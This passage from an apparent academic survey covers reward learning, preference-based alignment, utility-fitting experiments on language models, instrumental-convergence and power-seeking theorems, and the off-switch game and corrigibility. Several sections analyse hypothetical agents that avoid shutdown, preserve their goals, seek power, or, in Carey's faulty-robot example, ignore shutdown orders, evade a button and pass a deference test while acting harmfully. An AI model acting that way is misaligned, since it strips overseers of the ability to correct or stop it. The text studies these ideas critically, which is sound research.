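Suppose a machine learns these rewards correctly except that it gives packing a reward of 5, because people who are packing usually have something to look forward to. Under the learned rewards, the full cycle yields 105 every 102 days, or about 1.03 a day, while packing for ever yields 5 a day. An agent that maximises the learned rewards will therefore never leave for the holiday. Its true reward will be −1 a day, the lowest possible average.

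This kind of error is a natural result of how developers learn rewards. In a common method, people compare short clips of behaviour, and the training program treats their choices as judgements of only what happens in each clip. If people also consider what is likely to happen next, they will prefer a clip that ends with a packed suitcase to one that ends at a desk. Marklund and colleagues prove that if each clip shows a single step, and there are enough comparisons to link all the states, the program learns each state's value, which includes the rewards that will probably follow, instead of the reward for the state itself. With a 1% chance of leave, the agent then packs for ever whenever the holiday is worth more than about 1.01.

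The researchers expect similar failures wherever the rewarding state is hard to revisit and the step that leads to it is unrewarding but easy to repeat. They have proved this only for the three-state example, and they think their definition of the confusion is too strict to fit real reward functions exactly. Still, the example shows that rewarding useful steps can have worse effects than encouraging an agent to do a task the way a person would.

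### Whether preferences are the right target

*Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 research papers on giving AI systems human values. Most of those papers never defined values and used preferences as a substitute. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences would be the wrong target even if a machine could infer them perfectly.

They observe that people construct preferences from reasons and values, often only when they have to choose. Someone may have no common scale on which to compare a friendship with a career. Preferences also change, so an instruction to satisfy them does not specify which ones count. Expected utility theory does not distinguish acceptable preferences from unacceptable ones. A client who wants an accountant to falsify the accounts can have preferences just as coherent as those of a client who wants accurate accounts.

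Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, such as those of a good assistant, and that all stakeholders should negotiate those standards. An AI accountant would then refuse to forge accounts, however much the client wanted it to, because accountants should not do that.

A defender of preferences can answer that this objection attacks a crude version of the view. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that few philosophers think satisfying a preference always makes a person's life better. A more careful version might count only the preferences people would have if they were well informed, and it would include those of everyone the forged accounts might harm. Negotiation has the same difficulty, because the people negotiating have to express what they would accept, and someone has to interpret their answers and resolve their disagreements.

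This reply is convincing about evidence, because people's choices and stated preferences will remain one of the main ways to find out which standards they accept. It is less convincing about the target, because deciding which preferences are well informed enough to count, and how much weight each person's should have, requires a standard that does not come from the preferences themselves. The disagreement matters less for narrow tasks, such as choosing the clearer of two summaries. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned rewards for such tasks, provided people are willing to put everything that matters on one scale.

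### Fitting a utility function to a language model

Researchers have also used revealed preference to study the values of AI systems themselves. In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues gave language models pairs of outcomes, drawn from a list of 510 in 30 categories, and made them choose one from each pair. They then fitted a utility to every outcome. Their statistical model, which goes back to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, allows for inconsistent answers. The further apart two utilities are, the more often the language model should choose the outcome with the higher utility.

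According to *Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026), Mazeika and colleagues claimed that models' preferences were consistent, transitive and stable when the researchers repeated the questions, and that they were more coherent in larger and more capable models. They also claimed that developers had not intended some of these preferences, such as valuing the lives of people from some countries above those of people from others. If these preferences guided what models do, they would be a serious safety problem.

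Ajayi and colleagues tested whether the preferences extended to new cases. They took outcomes from the 2025 list and had a language model write three weaker and three stronger versions of each. To give an invented example, a village clinic might range from occasional visits by a nurse to a full surgical team. After checking for ambiguous cases, they kept 100 of these seven-step ladders. They compared every step with 30 fixed alternatives, asking each question 20 times. A model that chooses the clinic over some alternative should choose a better clinic over it at least as often.

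Each model therefore produced 3,000 sequences of seven percentages, and a sequence passed if the percentages never fell from one step to the next. The results for three sizes of GPT-5.4 were:

| Model | Passed without reasoning | Passed with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Letting a model reason before it answered improved its score considerably. Size had no consistent effect, and the mid-sized model scored highest both times, which counts against the claim that coherence grows with capability. The absolute scores are harder to interpret, because a sequence fails if it drops from 50% to 48% at a single step but passes if the model rejects every version of the clinic every time.

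### Whether preferred outcomes motivate a model

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, accepted that the rankings were coherent and tested whether they affected anything else. They fitted utilities for seven models in four domains: religions, animal species, countries and public policies. In the first three, the outcomes were numbers of lives saved in a given group. They then used the utilities to predict choices left out of the fitting, and were right 94.4% of the time on average and at least 88.9% for every model and domain.

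Next, they asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and to translate from Chinese. Each prompt described a competition and promised that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's work won. One version of the prompt offered an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and the other offered one from the bottom third. Three other language models judged 8,400 pairs of results without knowing which outcome the prompt had offered. The researchers also tested other changes to the prompts, to see whether anything would alter the quality of the work:

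| Change to the prompt | How often judges preferred the work from the changed prompt |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome instead of a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An added appeal to make a strong effort | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| A harmful cause instead of no sponsor | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance, and no model improved reliably on any of the four tasks. The appeal for effort shows that the models could do better work, but an outcome they had ranked highly did not lead them to do it. They might have ignored promises about an imaginary sponsor, but harmful causes did lower quality, so promises of this kind can have an effect. Developers had probably trained the models to avoid the harmful causes Zhou and Ackerman picked, which may explain the difference.

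This is not a problem for a behaviourist, because the utility function describes a model's choices between outcomes very well. A mentalist expects a preference to show up elsewhere too, and here it did not show up in writing quality, though that is only one place to look. Zhou and Ackerman cite an earlier study by Slama and colleagues, in which models' preferences did match the advice they gave about donations and the requests they refused, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

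### How the question affects the answer

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, found a more direct way to measure preferences. A language model's probabilities for the next word come from scores that it computes for each candidate:

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σ exp(uⱼ/τ)

Here uᵢ is the score for word i, the sum runs over all possible words, and τ is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. This is the same formula as the model of noisy human choice above, with 1/τ in place of β. An economist has to infer a shopper's utilities from what she buys, but anyone with access to a model's internals can read the scores directly.

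Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments with stated average returns and risks, and to reply with a single letter. For commercial models whose scores for each letter are private, they estimated those scores from repeated answers. All twelve models were risk averse to different degrees, meaning they would accept a lower average return for less risk. Their choices were transitive or nearly transitive, and they rejected investments that had both a lower return and a higher risk than the alternative.

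However, changing an option's position in the list could change its score. Adding a third option that was worse than one of the original two could also change how strongly a model preferred one of them over the other. A high score for the letter A therefore partly reflects the first option's appeal and partly how the question is set out. The order of preference stayed fairly stable, so these effects mattered mainly when two options were close. Buchanan and Foster also retrained an open model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices then closely matched the target. An investor could therefore have a model trained to match her own attitude to risk, which is not possible with a human adviser.

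Other software uses language models to estimate what a customer would want, given a description of the customer. Suppose a model estimates that a traveller would pay up to $400 for a flight that costs $300, and up to $500 for one that costs $350. The second flight is the better deal by $50. If we ask the model directly how much the second flight's price could rise before she had no preference between the two, it should answer $50.

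In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026), Ford, Bahk and colleagues ran this test on six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. They asked about flights, apartments and hotel rooms, with three customer descriptions for each, which made nine cases, and they asked every question 15 times. For five of the models, no single set of values fitted the average answers in any of the nine cases, and for Qwen 3.6 27B this was true in four of the nine. Even with the best-fitting values, the typical error was between 1.6% and 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and between 18.9% and 44.9% for hotels.

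Depending on the model, in up to 12.5% of the comparisons it clearly favoured different offers when asked in the two ways. The customer's booking would then depend on how a programmer had phrased the question. People's answers also depend on wording, but Ford and colleagues did not ask people the same questions, so their results do not show whether models are more sensitive to wording than people are.

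### Prospect theory

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, is the best-known account of how people depart from expected utility. First, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually what they have now, and each further dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. Second, losses matter λ times as much as equal gains. With λ = 2, someone will accept a 50/50 bet only if the possible win is more than twice the possible loss. Third, people replace probabilities with decision weights. One common formula is w(p) = exp(−β(−ln p)^α), where α and β vary from person to person. With α = 0.65 and β = 1, a 1% chance gets a weight of about 7% and a 99% chance about 95%, which helps explain why the same person might buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

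Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, looked for these patterns in language models. Models that reasoned before answering satisfied the axioms of expected utility more often than those that did not. The researchers then fitted prospect theory to one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B. It took a gamble almost exactly when the average payoff was higher than the sure amount. It weighted probabilities nearly correctly, valued each extra dollar about the same and showed little loss aversion.

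The model was not fully rational, though. It strongly preferred known odds to unknown ones, as people often do. People usually demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it, but the model did the reverse. Emotional instructions changed its behaviour drastically. When prompted to act mildly afraid, it refused every gamble. Fear makes people more cautious too, but rarely to that extent.

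Buchanan and Foster's models were all risk averse, whereas this one was close to neutral. The difference may be because their models had to answer with one letter and no reasoning. Risk aversion is compatible with expected utility, since it can result from a utility function that rises more slowly as wealth increases. Language models do depart from expected utility, but the departures measured so far only partly match those of people, and they depend heavily on the prompt and on whether the model reasons first.

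### The two verdicts

Machines can learn human values from revealed preference only if their assumptions correctly identify which choices are mistakes and which are only means to something else. No amount of observed behaviour can supply those assumptions or show that they hold for the people a machine serves, so its designers have to do both.

Revealed preference can be used to learn an AI system's own values only if "preference" is reinterpreted as a pattern of answers to one kind of question, asked in one way. The mathematics works, and the fitted utilities predict further answers to the same kind of question very accurately. Researchers have to test separately whether the system acts on that pattern elsewhere.

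## The value of resources and open options

Economists can predict some choices without knowing what an agent wants. Extra money cannot make a shopper worse off, whatever her tastes, because she can still buy everything she could afford before and leave the rest unspent. If v(w) is the highest utility she can reach with wealth w, then v(w′) ≥ v(w) whenever w′ > w. The argument requires only that she gives up nothing to get or keep the extra money.

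Adding a dish to a menu cannot lower the utility of the best dish on it. A longer menu is especially useful to someone who does not yet know what she will want. The economist David Kreps analysed this preference for flexibility in 1979. Suppose a traveller has to book today and is equally likely to want the beach or the mountains on the day she leaves. The trip she wants will have a utility of 10 and the other a utility of 4. A ticket to only one of them has an expected utility of 7, and a ticket that lets her choose on the day has an expected utility of 10. Kreps showed that people whose preferences between menus meet certain conditions behave as if they valued each menu by averaging the utility of its best item over their possible future tastes.

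An option has value only if there is some chance of using it, so the flexible ticket is worth nothing extra to a traveller who already knows she will want the beach.

### From flexibility to instrumental goals

Omohundro and Bostrom applied this kind of reasoning to machines whose goals nobody knows. Omohundro listed tendencies he called drives, which include protecting itself, acquiring resources, improving itself and preserving its goals. Bostrom's list is similar and adds developing better technology. He argued that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. He called this claim instrumental convergence.

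A machine whose only goal is to calculate the digits of π could calculate more with more computers, and none if someone dismantled it. Bostrom argued in 2014 that such a machine would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and remove potential threats, and that humans might be both resources and threats.

The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that Bostrom's definition conflates the claim that resources would be useful to have with the claim that it would be rational to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his ends, but he is not trying to become one because he values his time more and would probably fail. The classical result about wealth supports only the first claim, since it concerns money that an agent gets for free. To predict what an agent will do, we also need to know what it would have to give up to get the resources.

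### Power as an average over goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) turned the informal claim into theorems about Markov decision processes. In such a process, an agent moves between a finite number of states, and its action in each state determines the probabilities of the next state. A reward function assigns each state a number. The agent multiplies each reward by a discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, once for every step it has to wait. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the expected total of these discounted rewards.

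They defined power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measured it with this formula:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in state s, and V*(s, γ) is the highest discounted total reward the agent can expect from s onwards. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have, weighted by their probabilities. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and cannot change that reward. The factor in front converts the total to a reward per step, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

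Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, independently of the others. An agent that has been shut down stays in one state forever, so its power is the average value of a single reward, 1/2. An agent that can settle in whichever of two states has the higher reward has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. With three states to choose from, its power is 3/4.

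The power formula averages best outcomes, as in Kreps's result. Kreps's traveller is uncertain about her own future tastes, but the power formula reflects an observer's uncertainty about the agent's goals. The agent may pursue a single fixed goal throughout, so high power does not mean that this particular agent has any use for its options.

The same assumptions give a prediction about behaviour. A cleaning robot at a junction can turn left into a cupboard, where it will be switched off for good, or right towards three rooms, any of which it can stay in permanently. If only the long run matters and the rewards for the four places are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each place is equally likely to be the best. Turning right is therefore optimal three times in four. With 99 rooms, it would be optimal 99 times in 100.

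Turner and colleagues also give an argument that works for any set of rewards. Suppose the cupboard has a reward of 10 and the rooms have rewards of 1, 2 and 3, so that the optimal robot turns left. If we swap the cupboard's reward with that of any room, the optimal robot turns right. Of the 24 ways to assign these four rewards to the four places, 6 put the highest reward in the cupboard and 18 put it in a room.

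The general proof uses the same kind of swap. If the possibilities in one direction include a copy of those in the other, swapping rewards turns every reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger. So, of the ways to rearrange a function's rewards, at least as many favour the larger set as the smaller. Turner and colleagues mean this when they call an action optimal for "most" reward functions.

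Turner and colleagues applied the result to shutdown, which a model often represents as a single state with no way out. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities open. Most reward functions on the game's states therefore favour staying alive, even though few of them resemble the game's actual score. Turner and colleagues also conjectured, but did not prove, that optimal agents which care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

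### What the theorems depend on

Stating the claim mathematically made its assumptions visible, including one about the distribution of goals. The symmetry argument gives every rearrangement of the rewards equal weight, but developers do not choose rewards at random. If we know that a robot's highest reward is for the cupboard, we know that it will turn left, and the 18 arrangements that favour the rooms are irrelevant. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but reply that it may be hard to find rewards that do not encourage harmful power-seeking.

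The theorems also assume that the agent acts optimally. Turner and colleagues describe an environment where two of the final states can each be reached by only one action out of an astronomically large number. The formula counts both as options, but an agent learning by trial and error would almost certainly never find them. It would have more usable power in an environment with fewer final states that were easier to reach. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli extended the results to many decision procedures that are not optimal, provided that changing their parameters would redirect them to other goals.

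Finally, the results depend on the structure of the environment. Turner and colleagues give a case in which the route to more power is optimal only half as often as the alternative. The same numbers arise in an example with three towns. A driver wants to settle in the town she likes best, and she cannot turn back. She can go to Ashby, which has a road on to Barton and then Corby, or take a different road straight to Barton. Ashby gives her more power, 3/4 against 2/3, because all three towns are still available from there. But if each town is equally likely to be her favourite, going to Ashby is optimal only one time in three, because it delays her if she prefers Barton or Corby.

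### What an agent with random desires would do

Gallow grants Bostrom's assumption that a superintelligent agent, whom he calls Sia, could want anything. He gives every way the world could turn out, including what Sia does along the way, a random number for how much she wants it. Each number has the same average, is as likely to be above that average as below it by any given amount, and is independent of the others.

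In a single choice between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either, even if one is to take over a power station and the other is to carry on calculating π. She might want the electricity, but she might equally dislike the interruption.

Gallow does find three biases in more complicated decisions. The first is towards actions that leave less to chance. Suppose the desirability of each outcome follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The expected utility of an action with one certain outcome then also has a standard deviation of 1. If an action has two equally likely outcomes, good and bad draws partly cancel out, and the standard deviation falls to √(0.5² + 0.5²), or about 0.71. When there are at least three actions, those whose expected utilities vary more are more likely to rank highest, and so be chosen, but also more likely to rank lowest. The effect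 can be modest. In Gallow's illustration, the chances of choosing the three actions are 38%, 33% and 29%. He doubts that this bias favours acquiring resources or self-improvement, because their results are often hard to foresee.

The second bias is towards keeping her present desires. Suppose Sia will later choose between a and b, and that changing her desires now would make her choose a. If she keeps them, she can take whichever she now prefers. She is comparing the better of two outcomes with a single one, so if the values of all three are independent draws from the same distribution, she keeps her desires two times in three. Instrumental rationality in general may not require agents to preserve their goals, as Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. But the bias remains for the agents in Gallow's model, because an expected utility maximiser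 judges every option, including changing its utilities, by its present utilities.

The third bias is towards actions that lead to more choices. Suppose Sia is offered one prize a day for ten days, and taking a prize ends the game. On the first day she compares one prize with the best of nine others, so she will probably wait.

This is close to the theorem about open options, but Gallow shows that it differs from a bias towards survival. In his example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. Her desires are random, so they are as likely to favour death as life, and most of the available plans begin with a round of roulette, so she will probably play.

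A plan that starts by gaining power is therefore subject to opposing biases. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow explained that power leads to further choices, so there are more plans of this kind, which favors them, but their results are less predictable, which counts against them. He did not know which bias was stronger. He also pointed out that an option can be more likely than the alternatives and still be unlikely. For example, people asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but few will say either.

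Gallow and Turner's group reach different conclusions partly because they let agents care about different things. Gallow's hypothetical agent, Sia, may care about every detail of how she spends her time, in which case more electricity has no special appeal. If she cared only about how many digits of π she had found by the end of the year, the electricity would be very useful. Gallow himself says that the place to object to his argument is the way he distributes probability over desires. A developer who trains an agent to get results may well produce one that cares mainly about outcomes, but that depends on how training shapes the agent's desires.

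### When power predicts behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) defends a more limited version of instrumental convergence. In his model, an agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of lotteries over final outcomes. He assumes very little about the agent's unknown utility function: no outcome is favoured in advance, no utility function is ruled out, and the agent is not indifferent to everything.

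Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some additional ones. Tarsney proves that if an agent has random goals and breaks ties at random, it is more likely than not to choose the first position. The choice becomes practically certain if the first position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as money or computing power might. Survival usually expands an agent's options in a similar way, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which has roughly the same effect on the world as being destroyed, or do many other things.

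Gallow had warned that such results could be trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, but so are birthday candles that you can have without giving anything up. Tarsney replies that his results also imply that an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some risk of a bad outcome to reach it, provided the risk is small enough. He concedes that real options are rarely related so simply, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

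In those cases, an observer has to know more about the agent's goals. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent can choose between two kinds of influence. A veto removes one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. A boost raises one outcome's probability to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. The expected utilities depend on how easily the agent is satisfied:

| Agent's utilities | With a veto | With a boost |
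|---|---|---|
| 1 for three outcomes, 0 for the fourth | 1 | 5/6 |
| 1 for one outcome, 0 for the other three | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent prefers the veto if it is easy to please and the boost if it is hard to please. Tarsney uses this kind of example to prove that, given only his minimal assumptions, no complete ranking of positions by power can predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose.

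The problem matters less if an agent has a chance of absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for an expected utility maximiser, whatever it wants. Nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive, though the agent may decline it if the attempt would require large sacrifices or its existing prospects are good. Tarsney therefore thinks instrumental convergence is most informative about AI systems that could realistically dominate everyone else. It may not be very informative if future agents live among many rivals, as powerful people do now.

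### From useful power to catastrophe

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, asks whether these arguments support the claim that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. To support it, they must show that many agents would pursue power so far that success would be an existential catastrophe, not only that power would be useful to them or that they would pursue it to some extent. He notes that he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about nation-states, which can seek power without wiping out every competitor.

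One agent's power does not always reduce another's. Tarsney gives the example of friends ordering a pizza. Each would defer to whatever any other asked for, so each has absolute power over the toppings. Power becomes a source of conflict when agents want different things and will not give way.

Thorstad makes three objections specifically to Turner and colleagues' theorem. The first is that the theorem mainly concerns avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would explain why people might fail to stop a system already trying to disempower them, but not why the system would try.

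His second objection is that a designer could reverse the prediction by redrawing the map. Suppose the cupboard contained a thousand cells, and the robot could move between them but never leave the cupboard. There would now be a thousand final states on the left and three on the right, so most reward functions would favour the cupboard. A defender could reply that a sensible robot would treat all the cells as much the same. Thorstad is sympathetic to this reply, but he points out that the original argument also relied on counting states. He is right that the count alone cannot settle the question, because it depends on how finely the modeller divides up the world, and we need to know the agent's goals to tell which divisions matter to it.

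Third, Thorstad argues that we learn little about an agent's likely goals by shuffling the values it assigns to outcomes. Suppose a man values helping an old woman across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't show he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list would create many more arrangements in which he prefers crime, without making him any more likely to commit a crime. Likewise, an AI system gets its goals from training, which does not select them at random.

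Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár offered defenders a partial answer to this in 2023. They considered only goals that fit the rewards an agent received in training, and showed that under some simplifying assumptions the agent would still be likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Training can leave many goals possible, because agents that behave identically in training may want different things elsewhere. Their answer still depends on an assumption about which of these goals training tends to produce.

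Thorstad accepts that trained agents sometimes learn the wrong goal. For example, an agent trained to open chests with keys ignored the chests and collected keys when keys were plentiful. He argues that such failures mostly involve simple systems, and that language models understand instructions and morality far better. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about agents, because the preferences a model expresses in answers need not affect how it carries out a task, as Zhou and Ackerman's experiments with essays and sponsors showed. Researchers also run behavioural tests for power-seeking in current models, but each test covers only particular models and situations.

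Tarsney also replies on defenders' behalf that they may not need to show that catastrophe is likely. A 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about. This argument is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but his theorems do not establish that probability. They also do not estimate how often an agent would seek power when its chances were poor and failure would be very harmful to its goals. Tarsney considers that the most interesting calculation still to do.

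The classical results about wealth and flexibility apply to AI agents only under certain conditions. Free resources cannot reduce what an expected utility maximiser can achieve, whether it is a person or a machine. But anyone who predicts that an AI system will seek resources has to show that they would help with something it wants, and that the benefit to it outweighs what it would give up and risk to get them. To predict a catastrophe, they must also show that the system could succeed and that concern for the people in its way would not stop it. Both predictions need evidence about the goals that training produces.

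## The value of information and the off switch

An agent that expects to achieve more by staying on has a reason to prevent its own shutdown. A classical theorem about free information suggests that designers could give it a reason to leave its off switch alone by building it to treat the person at the switch as a source of information.

### Why free information cannot hurt

Suppose an office manager is thinking of cancelling a software subscription. There is a 60% chance that nobody needs the software, in which case cancelling has a utility of 10, and a 40% chance that someone does, in which case cancelling has a utility of −20. The expected utility of cancelling is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2, so she is better off keeping the subscription, which has a utility of 0. If she can first check a log that shows for certain whether anyone needs the software, she will cancel only if nobody does,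 and her expected utility rises to 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The general result compares two averages:

E[max U(a, s)] ≥ max E[U(a, s)]

Each maximum is over the available actions a, and each average is over the possible states s. On the left, the decision-maker learns the state before she chooses, and on the right she has to choose first. To prove the inequality, let b be the action that is best on average. In every state, the best action for that state is at least as good as b, so the left side is at least as large as the expected utility of b, which is the right side. The two sides are equal if the same action would be best whatever she learned, and the information is then worth nothing to her. Skyrms sets out the comparison for a free experiment that may shift the probabilities without revealing the state. The proof is the same, with expected utilities given each result in place of the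 utilities in each state.

The result is usually named after the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, says Savage also had it in 1954, and extends it to evidence that leaves the observer unsure what she saw, such as a glimpse in poor light. In 1966, the engineer Ronald Howard used the difference between the expected values with and without the information as the most a decision-maker should pay for it. For example, a company bidding for a contract should pay a spy no more than the amount by which knowing its rival's bid would raise its expected profit.

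The theorem is about expectations before the information arrives, so a misleading log could still lead the manager to cancel something her colleagues need. The theorem also requires that looking take no money, time or effort and not change the relevant events. A poker player who openly peeks at an opponent's card may end up worse off, because the opponent will bet differently. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls the conclusion false when stated without such conditions.

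### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, applied this reasoning to a robot that can disable its own off switch. The robot is considering an action and has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human; propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off; or switch itself off, which has a utility of 0. The robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility, but only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

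Suppose the robot is an AI assistant that could cancel the manager's subscription. It knows from the log who uses the software, but it doesn't know how much she would mind losing it. It thinks cancelling is worth 10 to her with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once therefore has an expected value of −2, and switching itself off is worth 0. If she never makes mistakes, waiting for her decision has an expected value of 6, because she will allow the cancellation only if she wants it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is never worse than the alternatives, and that it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

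Her decision is useful because it depends on what she wants. If lightning disabled the assistant half the time, regardless of the action's value, waiting would be worth 0.5 × (−2) = −1, so the assistant would do better to switch itself off. A robot never gains by waiting for a random event of this kind.

The classical theorem assumes a decision-maker who knows what she wants but is uncertain about the facts, whereas the assistant is uncertain about its own objective. The proof still works, because the manager's preferences can be one of the unknown features of the state s. But AI designers have usually treated the objective as known. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an agent that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace its uncertainty with an average and behave exactly as before. Such an assistant would treat cancelling as worth −2 and have no reason to ask. Once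 it can learn from the manager's decision, the average is no longer enough to determine what it should do.

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game, in which a person and a machine share a payoff but the machine is uncertain about the person's preferences. The machine has to infer those preferences from her behaviour, as in inverse reinforcement learning, while also acting on her behalf.

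### Corrigibility

Nate Soares and colleagues had described the property that designers want in 2015. They called an agent corrigible if it meets five conditions:

- it shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button;
- it does not try to stop people from pressing the button;
- it does not try to press the button itself or get someone else to press it;
- any agents it creates also obey shutdown commands;
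- it otherwise pursues its ordinary goal.

Soares and colleagues tried to achieve this by adjusting the agent's utility function, but at best they could make it indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) lists three approaches: indifference, ignorance (the agent behaves as if shutdown were certain not to happen), and the uncertainty used in the off-switch game. Thornley's incomplete preferences, described earlier, are a more recent alternative.

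### How much human error the agent will tolerate

Suppose the manager decides wrongly with probability p. She then allows a good cancellation with probability 1 − p and a bad one with probability p, so waiting is worth 0.6 × (1 − p) × 10 + 0.4 × p × (−20) = 6 − 14p. This is positive only if p is below 3/7, or about 43%. If p is higher, the assistant should switch itself off.

An assistant that is more confident in the action will bypass her instead, and it will do so at a lower error rate:

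| Probability that cancelling is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Waiting is best if p is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14p | 43% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11p | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1p | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 − 10p | Never better than acting |

An assistant that is certain which action is best gains nothing by asking its manager, even if she never makes mistakes, and any chance that she will make one is a reason not to ask. Sometimes we would want a machine to act without asking. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the child switch it off.

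They also analyse a human who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then the advantage of waiting over the best alternative is:

Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × P(C)

Here π is the probability that the human allows the action, π′ is how quickly that probability rises with the action's value, and P(C) is the probability that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains because her decisions depend on the action's value. This gain is larger when the robot is less certain. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random.

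In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so designers cannot simply make it as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty reduced the robot's usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance, in which a robot that is too certain has little reason to defer to a human it knows to be irrational, while one that is too uncertain asks so often that it is of little use.

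The relationship between human error and deference can reverse when there are two agents. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) let each agent either act or ask a person to choose for it. In some cases, the agents were unsure whether the best action for each depended on what the other did. An agent could then become more willing to accept supervision as the person became less rational.

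### An agent with the wrong model

The off-switch theorem assumes that the robot's beliefs about the human's preferences are correct. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can undermine this assumption. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the original form of the assistance game.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. There is a 10% chance that the program contains a sign error that makes the robot read −50 as 54.

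A faulty robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it would make the same choice even if the human told it which case they are in. It takes the risky action regardless of her orders, and then ignores an instruction to shut down. In 5% of runs this loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No run can gain more than 2, so the human loses on average whatever she orders.

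Carey then supposes that programmers hard-code the robot to obey shutdown instructions. The human can order the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one, which gives an average of 0.9. But a faulty robot will avoid any situation in which the button works, if it can. Giving it a large reward for shutting down makes properly working robots shut down too. A robot made indifferent to shutdown would, as described earlier, take the button apart if it had another use for the parts.

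Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a test for faulty models, in which a robot follows orders for a while and acts on its own judgement only if it could have predicted those orders. Carey argues that a robot might be unable to tell a harmful action from shutting down. It would believe it was predicting the human's choices perfectly, pass the test, and then always take the harmful action.

A defender of assistance games could say that the robot should also be uncertain about whether its own program is correct. Carey replies that the robot would then have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and that reasoning over every possible world and set of values would take far too much computation. His objection is strong because people need a shutdown button most when the designers have made a mistake elsewhere. He recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately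 and that the rest of the system has no reason to remove. He thinks this is feasible within an assistance game.

### An agent with little left to learn

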